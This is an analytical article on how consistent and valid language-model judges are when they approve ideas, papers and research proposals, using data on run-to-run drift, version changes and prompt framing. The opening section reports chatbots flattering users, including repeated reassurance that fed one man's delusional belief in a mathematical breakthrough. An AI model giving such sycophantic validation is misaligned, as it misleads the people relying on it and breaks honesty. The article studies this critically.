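# Can a language model's approval validate an idea? Consistency of model judgements and what agreement between models shows

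## What does it mean to use a model's approval as validation?

Many people now ask large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, whether an idea is any good. Someone describes a theory, a business plan or a research proposal to a chatbot, gets a reply calling it promising, and later mentions the reply as a point in the idea's favour. They are then using the reply as validation, as they might use a referee's report or an experienced colleague's opinion. Whether the reply deserves that weight depends on how it was produced, and above all on how often the same process gives a favourable answer to ideas that are wrong.

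Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Toronto, relied on a model's approval more than most people do. Over three weeks in May 2025 he spent nearly 300 hours talking to ChatGPT and came to believe that he had discovered a mathematical theory with powers such as breaking encryption and levitation, as Hill and Freedman reported in *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral. Here's How It Happens* (2025). He had doubts and, according to DT Next's reprint of the article, asked the chatbot for a reality check more than 50 times, but it reassured him each time. Chatbots' praise can be specific. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) quotes one that called a user's thought "exactly the kind of thing that becomes multibillion-dollar IP". *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* (2025), an essay by the pseudonymous eggsyntax, describes the usual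 pattern. The person has no peer-reviewed work in the field, and either the conversation is long or the chatbot's memory of earlier chats is on. The chatbot may even have presented the person's scepticism as a sign that the breakthrough is valid.

Software now takes the same step without a person in the conversation. A language model in this role is a judge, and its verdict can be a rating, a decision to accept or reject, or a preference between two items. An approval is a favourable verdict. *A Review of LLM-Assisted Ideation* (Li, Padilla and colleagues, 2025) treats evaluating and selecting ideas as a separate stage of the work people do with these models, and automated research systems have built that stage in. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) presents The AI Scientist, which proposes ideas in machine learning, discards those too similar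 to published work, runs experiments and writes a paper. An "Automated Reviewer" then produces five reviews of the paper, and the model, acting as a conference's area chair, uses them to decide whether to accept or reject it. The developers also use this reviewer to compare versions of their system, so they measure progress by a model's approval.

Other systems use the judge earlier, before anyone has run an experiment. Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) has one agent that acts as a "virtual peer reviewer" of hypotheses and another that compares them in pairs in a tournament, updating their ratings as in chess. In *MotivGraph-SoIQ* (2025), one model questions another about an idea's innovativeness, rationality and feasibility, and accepts the idea once it is "generally satisfied" with the answers. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), the human deals only with a managing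 agent. After its initial instructions, the research agent receives fixed messages telling it to resume, as well as a review and, if it asks for one, a critique, both from other agents. Because the judge decides which ideas get computing time, its errors at this stage can send that time to the wrong ideas. Yet *SoundnessBench* (2026) points out that evaluations of these systems do not directly test whether the models can tell a sound hypothesis and design from an unsound one before the experiments begin.

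AAAI, which runs a large annual AI conference, supplements the human reviews of papers for its 2027 meeting with an AI-generated review. The AI review gives no rating or recommendation, and people make the decisions. Models also grade other models on a large scale. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes model judges that measure a model's performance, those whose feedback is used to train a model, and those that label or generate data.

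### How a judge reaches a verdict

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next token of a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model predicts the next token at each position in a vast quantity of writing, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that really came next. The writing includes textbooks and proofs, and also press releases, polite referee reports and forum quarrels, so a pretrained model can continue a text about an idea with praise as easily as with criticism.

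The developers then refine the model for its intended uses, a stage that heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* calls post-training. In one common method, people compare two replies to the same request and pick the better one, and the developers adjust the model to make replies like the preferred ones more probable. A person may prefer a reply because it is correct, or because it is clear, warm or flattering, but the choice alone does not record the reason. This training can therefore reward sycophancy, a model's tendency to move its answer towards what the user seems to believe or want by more than the user's evidence justifies.

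A language model computes probabilities for the next token of its reply, the software draws one at random according to those probabilities, and the process repeats with that token added to the text. Many current models write out reasoning before they answer, and they generate it in the same way. A verdict therefore partly depends on chance. If a model answers "sound" to a proposal with probability 0.8 and "unsound" with probability 0.2, two separate requests will produce different verdicts 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). A person who asks once cannot tell whether the probability of "sound" was 0.8 or 0.99. Asking repeatedly and keeping the most favorable answer is worse, because a model that approves an idea only one time in five has a 67% chance of approving it at least once in five attempts.

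The probabilities depend on everything in the model's context, including the proposal, the developer's standing instructions, notes the software has saved from earlier chats, the user's tone, and the model's own previous replies. After ten rounds of praise, the model produces its eleventh verdict from a text that already describes the idea as good. Amanda Askell, who works on the behaviour of Anthropic's model Claude, has said that chatbots in long conversations can have difficulty recognising that they have drifted into absurdity and correcting course, according to Longreads' summary of the Brooks story. When Brooks asked his 50 questions, the chatbot's earlier answers could still influence each new one.

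### Consistency and validity

A judge is consistent if its verdict on an item stays the same when something irrelevant to the item's quality changes, such as the day or the page layout. It is valid if its verdict tracks what it is meant to measure. A judge can have either property without the other.

Suppose a proposal would test a headache remedy by giving it to thirty people and asking them a week later whether they feel better. The test has no comparison group, and most headaches pass within a week anyway. A judge that gives this proposal 8 out of 10 on Monday and on Friday, in formal and in casual wording, is consistent but wrong. Now suppose another proposal merits a 6, and a judge gives it 3, 9, 5 and 7 on four occasions. The average is right, but anyone who asks only once will get a misleading score. Chehbouni and colleagues, using terms from measurement theory in the social sciences,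 call the first fault systematic error, a matter of validity, and the second random error, a matter of reliability. Averaging many verdicts brings the erratic judge's score closer to 6 but leaves the steady judge's at 8. *SciDER* (2026), which describes a research agent, addresses drift between runs by having the judge rank ideas instead of scoring each one. That may steady the selection, but a judge that systematically prefers the wrong ideas will still rank them first.

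*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines the distinction precisely. It treats a judge as a function that takes an item and a criterion and returns a verdict, and it assumes that each item has a correct verdict under that criterion. S is the probability that the judge's verdict stays the same after an edit that doesn't change the correct verdict. R is the probability that the judge's verdict changes after an edit that does change the correct verdict. For example, if the criterion is whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence, reordering the clauses shouldn't change the verdict, but replacing "in this basin" with "in all basins" should. Which edits should change the verdict depends on the criterion, so a change of tone should affect a judgement of tone but not a judgement of evidence.

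Chen and colleagues prove that neither S nor R constrains the other. A judge that returns the same verdict for every input has a perfect S of 1 and an R of 0, and they compare it to a thermometer stuck at one reading. It would pass any test of consistency. Even high scores on both measures don't establish validity in the ordinary sense, because R measures whether a verdict changes but not in which direction. For example, a judge that called every sound idea unsound and every unsound idea sound would score 1 on both.

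A model's judgement also has to be validated as a measure of something specific. *SoundnessBench* tests judgements of whether a proposal is methodologically sound. It explicitly does not cover predicting a paper's acceptance or impact, since some weaknesses show only once the experiments have run. Yamada and colleagues test their Automated Reviewer against the decisions of a machine learning conference. A judge could do well on one of these tests and badly on the other. Chehbouni and colleagues argue that agreement with human judgements is good evidence of validity only if the human judgements are themselves valid, so a judge that reproduces reviewers' decisions may also reproduce their mistakes.

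### How much an approval should change one's mind

Two rates determine how strongly an approval supports an idea: the share of sound ideas that the judge approves, and the share of unsound ideas that it approves (the false-positive rate). Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio of an approval.

Imagine a judge that approves 90% of sound ideas and 30% of unsound ones. Its approval has a likelihood ratio of 3. Imagine also that one idea in ten is sound, so that an idea has a 10% chance before the judge sees it (the prior). Out of 1,000 such ideas the judge would sort them like this:

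| | Approved | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Unsound | 270 | 630 | 900 |
| Total | 360 | 640 | 1,000 |

Of the 360 approved ideas, 90 are sound, which is 25%. We can get the same answer from the odds, which are the chance that an idea is sound relative to the chance that it is not. The prior odds are 1 to 9, and multiplying them by the likelihood ratio of 3 gives 3 to 9, or a probability of 25%. Approval raises the probability that an idea is sound from 10% to 25%, so an approved idea is still probably unsound. Three quarters of the approvals are wrong because there were so many more unsound ideas to begin with. A false-positive rate of 30% therefore doesn't mean that 70% of approvals are right. For one approval to raise the probability from 10% to 90%, the likelihood ratio would have to be 81. A judge that approves 90% of sound ideas would need a false-positive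 rate of about 1% to reach that ratio.

A rejection by the same judge is worth more. It leaves 10 sound ideas among 640, under 2%.

If a judge approves everything, both rates are 100%, the ratio is 1, and the idea stays at 10%. The user learns nothing about whether the idea is sound, even if the praise is detailed and sounds expert. Strictness alone does not make approval more informative either. A judge that approves 30% of sound ideas and 10% of unsound ones is much stricter than the first judge, but its ratio is also 3. Yamada and colleagues include an extreme case among their baselines, an imaginary reviewer that rejects every paper. Its false-positive rate is zero, but it also rejects every good paper.

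The probability that an approved claim is real depends as much on its prior probability as on the judge. eggsyntax observes that many more people have been fooled by a chatbot than have made a real breakthrough with one. If one such claim in a thousand is real, an approval with a likelihood ratio of 3 raises the probability to 0.3%. Other facts about a claim can have a likelihood ratio below 1, which lowers the probability. 4gravitons (2026), a former physicist who now works as a science journalist, argues in *Showing Me Your Amateur Breakthrough Is Evidence That It's Wrong* that people with a good idea in a field will have read its papers and will know which few specialists to write to. Someone who writes to him instead is therefore more likely to have talked themselves into something nonsensical.

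None of these rates is a fixed property of a model, since the verdict depends on the whole conversation. Suppose that a user's enthusiasm raises the approval rate for unsound ideas from 30% to 90%, while the rate for sound ideas stays at 90%. The ratio of the two rates then falls from 3 to 1, although the model and the ideas haven't changed. Anyone who relies on an approval therefore needs to know whether it depends on the idea or on things like the wording of the request, the name attached to the proposal and the hopes the user has revealed.

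People who distrust one model often ask another, but how much the second model's agreement adds depends on whether it makes the same errors as the first. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) explains that the reasoning behind panels of models is that if models from different companies learned from different data and make different errors, a majority of them should be hard to fool. Two judges like the one in the table, with independent errors, would together raise the idea's probability from 10% to 50%, because each approval multiplies the odds by 3. If the second judge approves exactly what the first approves, the probability stays at 25%, the figure after one approval, however many such judges are added. In Brooks's case the second model, Google's Gemini, disagreed with the first, and this finally ended his belief in the theory.

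## Does a model give the same verdict twice, and do other models and versions give it too?

Consistency is easier to measure than validity, because you can check whether two verdicts on an item match without knowing whether the item is sound. Most of the measurements below come from peer review in machine learning, and many from ICLR, a large annual conference that makes its submissions and their human reviews public. The simplest test is to have the same model review the same paper again with nothing changed.

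### The same model, run again

For *Can We Believe AI Peer Review?* (2026), Zongrui Yang and colleagues at the University of Auckland had language models review 200 ICLR papers ten times each under identical conditions, producing nearly 14,000 reviews. Voss (2026) reports in *56.5% Score Drift* that the most consistent model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, gave 56.5% of the papers the same score in all ten runs. For GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, also from OpenAI, the figure was in the low thirties. But depending on the model, scores for 91.5% to 100% of the papers stayed within one point across all ten runs.

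GPT-6 Sol gave 56.5% of the papers the same score in all ten runs, but any two runs would match more often than that. If no paper receives more than two different scores, two runs would probably match between 78% and 90% of the time. The higher figure assumes that every paper has the same risk, about 5.5%, of getting an unusual score on each run (0.945 to the tenth power is 0.57). The lower figure assumes that 56.5% of the papers always get the same score and the rest are equally likely to get either of two scores. Voss argues that a reviewer who gives a paper 6 one week and 7 the next has failed at the most basic task. That is too severe for a score used as a rough opinion, but fair if a 7 gets the paper accepted and a 6 does not.

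Because scores vary between identical runs, a change of wording or model counts as having an effect only if it moves scores more than a rerun does. *Style over Substance?* (2026) therefore had each of its models review ten papers ten times, and compared the effect of rewriting a paper's language with the variation between those runs.

A verdict that combines many small judgements can be less steady than its parts. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write follow-ups to scientific papers and used a model to grade each one against a list of conditions that a scientist had approved. They ran two candidate judges four times each on the same 52 submissions. GPT-6 Astra gave 86.5% of them the same overall grade all four times, compared with 57.7% for Claude Opus 5.5. On the individual conditions, however, Claude Opus 5.5 was slightly steadier. It gave the same answer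 in all four runs on 94.9% of the conditions specific to the research question, compared with 89.7% for GPT-6 Astra.

The explanation is that a submission has to meet every condition to pass, so one changed answer can change the grade. A judge that recognises each of 20 fulfilled conditions 98% of the time will pass a flawless submission in only 67% of its runs. If a submission clearly fails several conditions, a changed answer on another one doesn't affect the grade. Lee and colleagues infer that Claude Opus 5.5's answers changed more often on the conditions that decided the grade. They also give a less flattering reason for GPT-6 Astra's consistency. It never passed a submission as both honest and complete, so its runs agreed perfectly on that combined verdict.

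*Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026) found the same effect with conference papers. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol repeated all 24 of their ratings in a second run, but each model had given the same rating to 23 of the 24 papers.

### The next version

Developers replace their models within months. Anthropic released five versions of Claude Opus between February and September 2026, so a person who returns to a chatbot after a few months may be using a different model. To measure how such changes affect verdicts, Guo had twenty models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic review submissions to ICLR 2027 between 8 and 15 November 2026. By then the conference had released the human reviews but not its decisions, so no model could have learned in training which papers were accepted. That is a real risk with older papers. Claude Opus 5.5, given the titles of 60 papers that ICLR had decided on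 the year before, named a first author for 27 and was right each time.

Each model read the main text of a paper without the authors' names and filled in the conference's review form, which ends in a rating from 1 (clear rejection) to 4 (clear acceptance). It then estimated the paper's percentile among all submissions, with 100 for the strongest. Guo calls the share of papers rated 3 or 4 the accept share. The table gives each model's accept share for 24 papers (22 for Claude Opus 4.6), along with the rank correlation between the model's percentiles and the average human rating. A rank correlation of 1 means that two lists are in the same order, and 0 means that their orders have no overall tendency to match.

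| Model | Released in 2026 | Accept share | Rank correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February | 82% | 0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April | 46% | 0.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May | 54% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 17% | 0.52 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September | 12% | 0.43 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September | 79% | 0.41 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | September | 33% | 0.31 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October | 8% | 0.43 |
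| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | November | 8% | 0.49 |
| Human reviewers | | 31% | |

Because 24 papers is a small sample, Guo preregistered a larger test on randomly drawn submissions. Claude Opus 4.6 accepted 62% of 183 papers, while Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 10%. Ninety-five papers moved from acceptance to rejection and none moved the other way. Gemini 3.8 Flash accepted 68% of 60 papers and Gemini 4 Hydrogen accepted 15%, again with no paper moving from rejection to acceptance. Chance variation between runs is far too small to explain these drops. When Guo reran these four models on the smaller sample, between one and five papers switched between acceptance and rejection, and both Gemini models moved papers in each direction. Stating the conference's acceptance rate did not remove the difference between versions. When told to rate roughly the top 30% of submissions a 3 or 4, Claude Opus 4.6 accepted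 92% and Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 12%.

Only some updates make a model much stricter. Of eleven updates from one generation to the next, six lowered the accept share by 25 points or more, and the other five changed it by 12 at most. OpenAI's models were strict throughout, with accept shares between 0% and 29%. The gap between two versions also depends on the papers they judge. Between the oldest and newest Opus, it was 68 points on the first sample, 44 on a further 57 submissions, and only 14 on 21 papers from the previous year's conference. The Gemini pair may differ in more than age, because Google has used the name Flash for its faster, cheaper models. Severity also shifts between versions outside conference reviewing. Guo cites Sunkavalli's (2026) audit of essay scoring, which found a shift in all five comparisons between versions.

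### Harsher critiques or harsher scores

A newer version could become stricter in two ways. It could find more fault with a paper, or it could mark the paper down further for the same faults. Guo separated these by swapping critiques. He took the reviews that two versions had written of the same papers, removed every score and recommendation, and had each version rate every stripped critique in a fresh session without seeing the paper. For the 57 further submissions, the accept shares were:

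| | Rated by Claude Opus 4.6 | Rated by Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Critiques by Claude Opus 4.6 | 25% | 44% |
| Critiques by Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 7% |

Down each column, only the critique's writer changes, and the accept share falls by 25 points in one column and 37 in the other, an average of 31. Across each row, only the scorer changes, and the accept share rises by 19 and 7 points, an average of 13. So Claude Opus 5.5 was more lenient when scoring with the same critique, but the critiques it wrote lowered the accept share much more.

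Together these two effects account for an 18-point fall in the acceptance rate, but the rates in the full reviews of these papers differed by 44 points (58% against 14%). The other 26 points come from differences between each version's original ratings and the ratings it later gave based on its own critiques. Claude Opus 4.6 accepted 58% of the papers in its reviews but only 25% when it later rated its own critiques, so its original ratings were much more favourable than its written comments supported. For Claude Opus 5.5 the difference was only 7 points.

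Some of that kindness may have come from the paper itself, which a scorer given only the critiques cannot see. Guo repeated the swap on 22 papers, this time showing the scorer the paper as well. The difference in kindness shrank from 39 points to 18, and Claude Opus 5.5 was now the harsher scorer, by 14 points. Which version scores more harshly therefore depends on the set-up, but the effect of the critiques was similar, at 36 points here and 35 on all 79 papers when GPT-6.1 Sol rated them instead. For the Gemini pair, the critiques accounted for 51 of the 71 points between the two versions.

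Tone explains part of the effect. When a model rewrote every Opus critique in neutral language, keeping each technical point, the effect fell from 35 points to 24. The rest comes largely from the number of weaknesses listed, a median of 27 per paper in the rewritten critiques for Claude Opus 5.5 and 12 for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-6.1 Sol checked these weaknesses against the text of 30 papers and found support for 83% of the newer version's and 87% of the older one's. This check is also a model's judgement, but if it is right, the newer version reads more thoroughly and invents weaknesses at a similar rate. A longer list of real weaknesses still doesn't settle whether a paper deserves acceptance, because good papers have weaknesses too. Claude Opus 5.5 rated 12 papers that had won awards at recent conferences and that it did not recognise, and it put 7 on the reject side.

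### Why the ranking held

The accept shares of the two Opus versions differ by 44 points on the 57 papers, but the percentiles they give those papers have a rank correlation of 0.73. An invented example shows how both can be true. An old version places five papers at the 80th, 70th, 60th, 50th and 40th percentiles and accepts the four above the 42nd. The new version places them in the same order, at the 65th, 55th, 45th, 35th and 25th, and accepts the two above the 52nd.

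Both kinds of shift appeared in the data. Claude Opus 4.6 gave a 3 to papers it placed above the 42nd percentile, while later versions set that threshold between the 52nd and 58th. When Guo asked only for a percentile and a chance of acceptance, Claude Opus 5.5 also placed the median paper lower, at 41 compared with 65. The two Gemini models set the threshold at nearly the same point, around the 60th percentile, but their placement of the median paper fell from 75 to 56.5.

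The order of the papers did change somewhat between the two Opus versions. They correlate at 0.73, while two runs of the same version correlate at 0.87 to 0.94. If each version accepts its own top 30% by percentile, the two agree on about 46 of 56 papers, whereas by their ratings they agree on only 32. Even so, the other version leaves out about 5 of the 17 papers that one version selects. The order changed much more in some of OpenAI's product lines. On the small sample, percentiles from GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-6.1 Terra correlate at 0.40. Those from GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna correlate at 0.10, so these two versions hardly agree on the order.

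A stable ranking is useful only if it is a good one, and human reviewers are an uncertain standard for checking that. Across 36,464 submissions to ICLR 2027, one reviewer's rating correlates with the average of the other two at 0.20. On 99 papers, Claude Opus 5.5 correlated at 0.44 with the average of two reviewers, compared with 0.23 for a third human, though the 95% interval for the difference (-0.01 to +0.42) just includes zero. ICLR announces its decisions on 16 December 2026. Guo has registered plans to test on that date whether the models' percentiles predict acceptance as well as a single human's score does, and whether the older and newer versions predict it equally well.

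### Another developer's model

Hamroun (2026), in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, asked four models, two proprietary and two with freely downloadable weights, to review 200 articles published in 2026 by 20 scientific and medical journals, including *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. The models did not see one another's reviews. Of the 800 reviews, 605 recommended major revision or rejection, but one model did so for 17.5% of the articles and another for 100%, so those two disagreed on at least 165 of the 200. Editors had already accepted every article. That does not prove that each is sound, and some of the harsh verdicts may be deserved, but flaws in the articles cannot explain why models reviewing the same articles differed so much.

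Hamroun then planted one methodological or statistical flaw, suited to the field, in each manuscript. The models found between 17.0% and 60.5% of these flaws. Researchers therefore can't take a clean report from one of these models as a sign that their methods are sound, and a request for major revision may be unrelated to the actual flaw.

Models from different developers also report different kinds of problems. In Guo's sample, the Gemini 4 models reported mathematical or technical errors in 33% to 62% of their reviews, compared with 8% to 29% for OpenAI's models. OpenAI's models objected that claims went beyond the evidence in 50% to 79% of reviews, compared with 17% to 33% for the Gemini models. Models that report the same problem can still rate a paper differently. Four models noted the same discrepancy between the abstract and a later section of a paper that had won an award at another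 conference, but rated the paper 4, 4, 3 and 2.

Human verdicts also depend on the judge. *The Review Lottery* (2026) reports that when NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, put 166 papers through review twice in 2014, the two outcomes differed for 43 of them (25.9%). Conference committees usually work towards a similar acceptance rate, so they disagree mainly about which papers to take. Hamroun's models had no common rate. When Guo imposed one on the two Opus versions, by letting each accept its top 30%, they disagreed on about 17% of papers. Two versions from one developer are more alike than two separate committees, but the comparison suggests that much of the disagreement between models is about how good a paper must be to be accepted.

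### Strictness and ordering

A judge's strictness is how good an item must be for the judge to approve it, and its ordering is how it ranks the items. In these studies, strictness varies very widely, while ordering usually varies less, at least between versions of one model. There is less evidence about models from different developers, but Guo cites a study by Han and Kim (2026) in which replacing a judge with another provider's model changed the ranking of the systems being compared.

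A single model's scores can also move much closer to human scores while its ranking of the papers barely improves. *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review* (2026) compares models' scores with human ones for 7,083 papers submitted to ICLR 2024. By Guo's summary, adding guidance for area chairs to the request cut the average distance from the human scores from 1.46 points to 0.20, but the rank correlation rose only from 0.377 to 0.387. Poorly calibrated ratings can also hide some ability to rank papers. On papers from ICLR 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol's ratings separated accepted from rejected papers no better than chance, because it gives both strong and weak papers a 2. Its percentiles were somewhat more informative, with an accepted paper placed above a rejected one about 66% of the time.

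A fixed pass mark is unreliable if strictness varies between models. A journal that flagged every paper rated below 3 would have flagged 4 of 22 papers with Claude Opus 4.6 and 21 of 24 with Claude Opus 5.5. Changes in strictness also distort comparisons over time. Yamada and colleagues measure versions of The AI Scientist by their Automated Reviewer's verdicts. If they changed the model behind the reviewer between two measurements, the scores would suddenly fall or rise even if the papers were equally good. Rescoring the old papers with the new model would avoid this.

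Ranking errors do harm when a system has to choose among candidates, as in Co-Scientist's tournament of hypotheses. Whether the judge is generous or severe with all the hypotheses doesn't affect which one wins.

Someone who brings a single idea to a chatbot has no other ideas to rank it against, so the verdict depends entirely on how strict the model is. The same paper could easily have been accepted in February and rejected in September. Getting a second opinion from a more lenient version doesn't help either. In Guo's random sample, Claude Opus 4.6 had accepted every paper that Claude Opus 5.5 accepted, so an author with the newer version's approval would have learned nothing by asking the older one.

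## How far does the wording of the request decide the verdict?

A user can make the same model stricter or more lenient by wording the request differently. *GraphEval* (Feng, Sun and You, 2025) illustrates this with one research idea and three versions of the prompt, the instructions a model receives along with the item. One version is neutral, one is slanted positively and one negatively. The verdict changed drastically between versions, though the model leaned towards "Accept" overall. The prompt is part of a request's framing, which is everything besides the item's content that presents the item in a certain light, including a stated author or the order in which two items appear.

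A single idea is weak evidence, and Feng and colleagues had reason to pick a striking one because they were introducing a method meant to replace simple prompting. *SoundnessBench* makes the same kind of comparison with more than a thousand research proposals that people had already rated for soundness.

### Proposals with the results removed

The researchers began with 35,209 submissions to ICLR from 2022 to 2026. ICLR's reviewers give each paper a soundness score as well as an overall rating. The researchers kept papers whose reviewers were fairly confident and largely agreed about soundness. They labelled a paper sound if its average soundness score was at least 3 and unsound if it was at most 2, and dropped those in between.

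Gemini 2.5 Pro then turned each paper back into a proposal by copying out the hypothesis and planned experiments, as close to word for word as possible, and leaving out the results. To catch copying mistakes, other models split each proposal into single factual claims and checked them against passages of the paper. The researchers discarded any proposal with fewer than 70% of its claims supported. This left 1,099 proposals, 641 sound and 458 unsound. The hypothesis of one unsound proposal is that a neural network will form more "individualized" representations if it applies the absolute value function to its internal signals. The only planned test uses a standard set of handwritten digits. Reviewers gave the original paper an average soundness score of 1.0.

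Those reviewers had read complete papers, but the models would see only plans. Twelve machine learning researchers therefore judged 327 of the proposals, with one researcher per proposal. They saw only the hypothesis and experimental plan, not the labels.

### The same proposals under two prompts

Twelve models each wrote a justification for every proposal and then classified its rigour as high or low. The standard prompt gives the model the role of an expert reviewer and describes the two classes. A "low" proposal has, for example, a vague hypothesis, fundamental flaws or no controls, while a "high" one has a clear hypothesis and rigorous, controlled experiments. The strict prompt gives the model the role of a strict area chair and adds the instruction "If information is incomplete or ambiguous, prefer low."

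The table shows the share of proposals that five of the models approved, and the average for all twelve.

| Model | Unsound, standard prompt | Sound, standard prompt | Unsound, strict prompt | Sound, strict prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.0% | 99.4% | 60.7% | 76.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.3% | 98.1% | 23.6% | 60.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.8% | 97.2% | 27.8% | 66.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62.8% | 94.8% | 5.6% | 18.8% |
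| GPT-5.4 | 35.4% | 74.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average of twelve models | 74.0% | 91.8% | 19.9% | 36.2% |

Under the standard prompt, the models approved about three quarters of the unsound proposals. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) found similar leniency towards complete papers, with a model's ratings high enough to make 95.8% of ICLR's rejected papers acceptable. Under the strict prompt, the models approved only about a fifth of the unsound proposals, but they also rejected nearly two thirds of the sound ones. Averaging the models' accuracy on sound proposals and on unsound proposals gives 59% under the standard prompt and 58% under the strict one, compared with 50% for random guessing.

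GPT-5.4 scored 70% on this measure under the standard prompt, the best of the twelve models. Under the strict prompt it rejected all 1,099 proposals, so its verdicts did nothing to distinguish between them. The rule about incomplete information probably explains this, since a short extract from a paper always leaves something out. Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 63% under the standard prompt to 69% under the strict one, but it would have been wrong to recommend the strict wording for GPT-5.4 on the basis of that result.

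These models all date from early 2026 or earlier, and Claude Opus 4.6 was the most lenient of the Opus versions Guo compared, so a current model might well approve fewer proposals under the standard prompt.

### What an approval is worth under each prompt

We can use the averages to calculate how much an approval should change one's mind. An approval has a likelihood ratio of 91.8 / 74.0, or 1.24, under the standard prompt and 36.2 / 19.9, or 1.82, under the strict prompt. Suppose an idea has a 30% chance of being sound before a model sees it, odds of 3 to 7, or 0.43. An approval under the standard prompt raises the odds to 0.43 × 1.24 = 0.53, a probability of 35%. An approval under the strict prompt instead raises them to 0.43 × 1.82 = 0.78, a probability of 44%.

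Similarly, dividing the share of unsound proposals that the models rejected by the share of sound ones they rejected shows how strongly a rejection counts against an idea.

| | Standard prompt | Strict prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio of an approval | 1.24 | 1.82 |
| A 30% chance after an approval | 35% | 44% |
| Likelihood ratio of a rejection, against the idea | 3.2 | 1.26 |
| A 30% chance after a rejection | 12% | 25% |

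Under the standard prompt, a rejection is much stronger evidence than an approval, because the models rejected only 8.2% of sound proposals but 26.0% of unsound ones. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 2.8% of sound proposals and 28.2% of unsound ones, a ratio of 10, so its rejection would lower a 30% chance that a proposal is sound to about 4%. The strict prompt reverses the pattern, and its rejections carry little information. In both cases, the more informative verdict is the one that goes against the prompt's lean, so a person learns almost nothing from praise after asking a lenient question or from harsh criticism after demanding it.

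Multiplying 1.24 by 1.82 isn't valid when the same model is given both the standard and strict prompts, because a proposal that passes the strict prompt would nearly always pass the standard one too.

These are ratios of averages over twelve models, and individual models vary considerably. Under the standard prompt, the ratio for an approval runs from 0.98 for Kimi Linear, which approved a slightly larger share of the unsound proposals than of the sound ones, to 2.1 for GPT-5.4. Under the strict prompt, it reaches 3.8 for Qwen3.5-122B, which approved 16.8% of sound proposals and 4.4% of unsound ones. GPT-5.4 has no ratio under the strict prompt because it approved nothing.

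### A higher threshold or better discrimination

The rise from 1.24 to 1.82 mostly shows that the strict prompt made the models apply a higher standard, not that it made them judge more carefully.

Suppose a judge scores each proposal and approves those above a threshold. Sound proposals score higher on average than unsound ones, but the two groups overlap. The judge's ability to tell them apart, called discrimination, depends on how far apart the groups' scores are, not on the threshold. If the judge raises the threshold, it approves fewer proposals of both kinds. An approval becomes stronger evidence that a proposal is sound, because sound proposals make up a larger share of the highest scores, while a rejection becomes weaker evidence that a proposal is unsound.

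Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study human judgements, puts a number on this. It calls discrimination "sensitivity" and the threshold the "criterion". If the impressions in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the distance between their averages, in standard deviations, is

d′ = z(share of sound items approved) − z(share of unsound items approved),

where z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. For Claude Opus 4.6 under the standard prompt, d′ is 1.91 − 0.58 = 1.33. Under the strict prompt it is 0.42 − (−0.59) = 1.01. So even the model that gained from the strict prompt did not discriminate better. It gained because its threshold had been far too low, and the new one fell between the two groups. With its original discrimination and the new false-positive rate of 27.8%, it would have approved about 77% of the sound proposals instead of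 66%. Gemini 3 Flash shows the same pattern, with a fall from 1.22 to 0.98. The assumption of equal bell curves is a rough one, so the size of these falls means less than the absence of any rise.

One reason to expect this is that a stricter instruction specifies what the model should do when in doubt but adds no information about the proposal. The strict prompt does list missing controls and weak baselines, which could help if the model would otherwise miss them, but overlooking faults may not be the main problem. One unsound proposal aimed to process speech more efficiently but listed no measure of efficiency. GPT-5.4 pointed out the omission, called it important, and still approved the proposal.

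The models do distinguish sound proposals from unsound ones when the flaws are obvious. Replacing the datasets and measures in 100 sound proposals with ones from an unrelated field reduced GPT-5.4's approval rate from 77% to 1%. Most of the unsound proposals in the benchmark have subtler flaws.

Ratings of complete papers show the same pattern. *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review* tested ten prompts with one model, DeepSeek-V3.2. Guidance for area chairs moved scores much closer to human ones but hardly improved the ranking, and the rank correlation with human ratings stayed between 0.32 and 0.42 across all ten prompts. One prompt told the model to form a preliminary rating and then usually lower it by about a point. Of the ten, it produced the average rating closest to the human one, only about 0.05 points higher, but the worst ranking of the papers.

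Among the ten prompts, adding the conference's guidelines for reviewers and its rules of conduct hardly changed the average rating. The guidance for area chairs, which included choosing the lower rating when undecided, did change it. Ordinary rewording may matter much less. *Style over Substance?*, which measured how a paper's language affects its score, found the same effects with several versions of its reviewing prompt. Some researchers argue that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from rigid ways of scoring models' answers, an objection that *JudgeSense* (2026) discusses. Rigid scoring can hardly explain the SoundnessBench result, because each model had only two possible answers and the researchers changed the rule for choosing between them.

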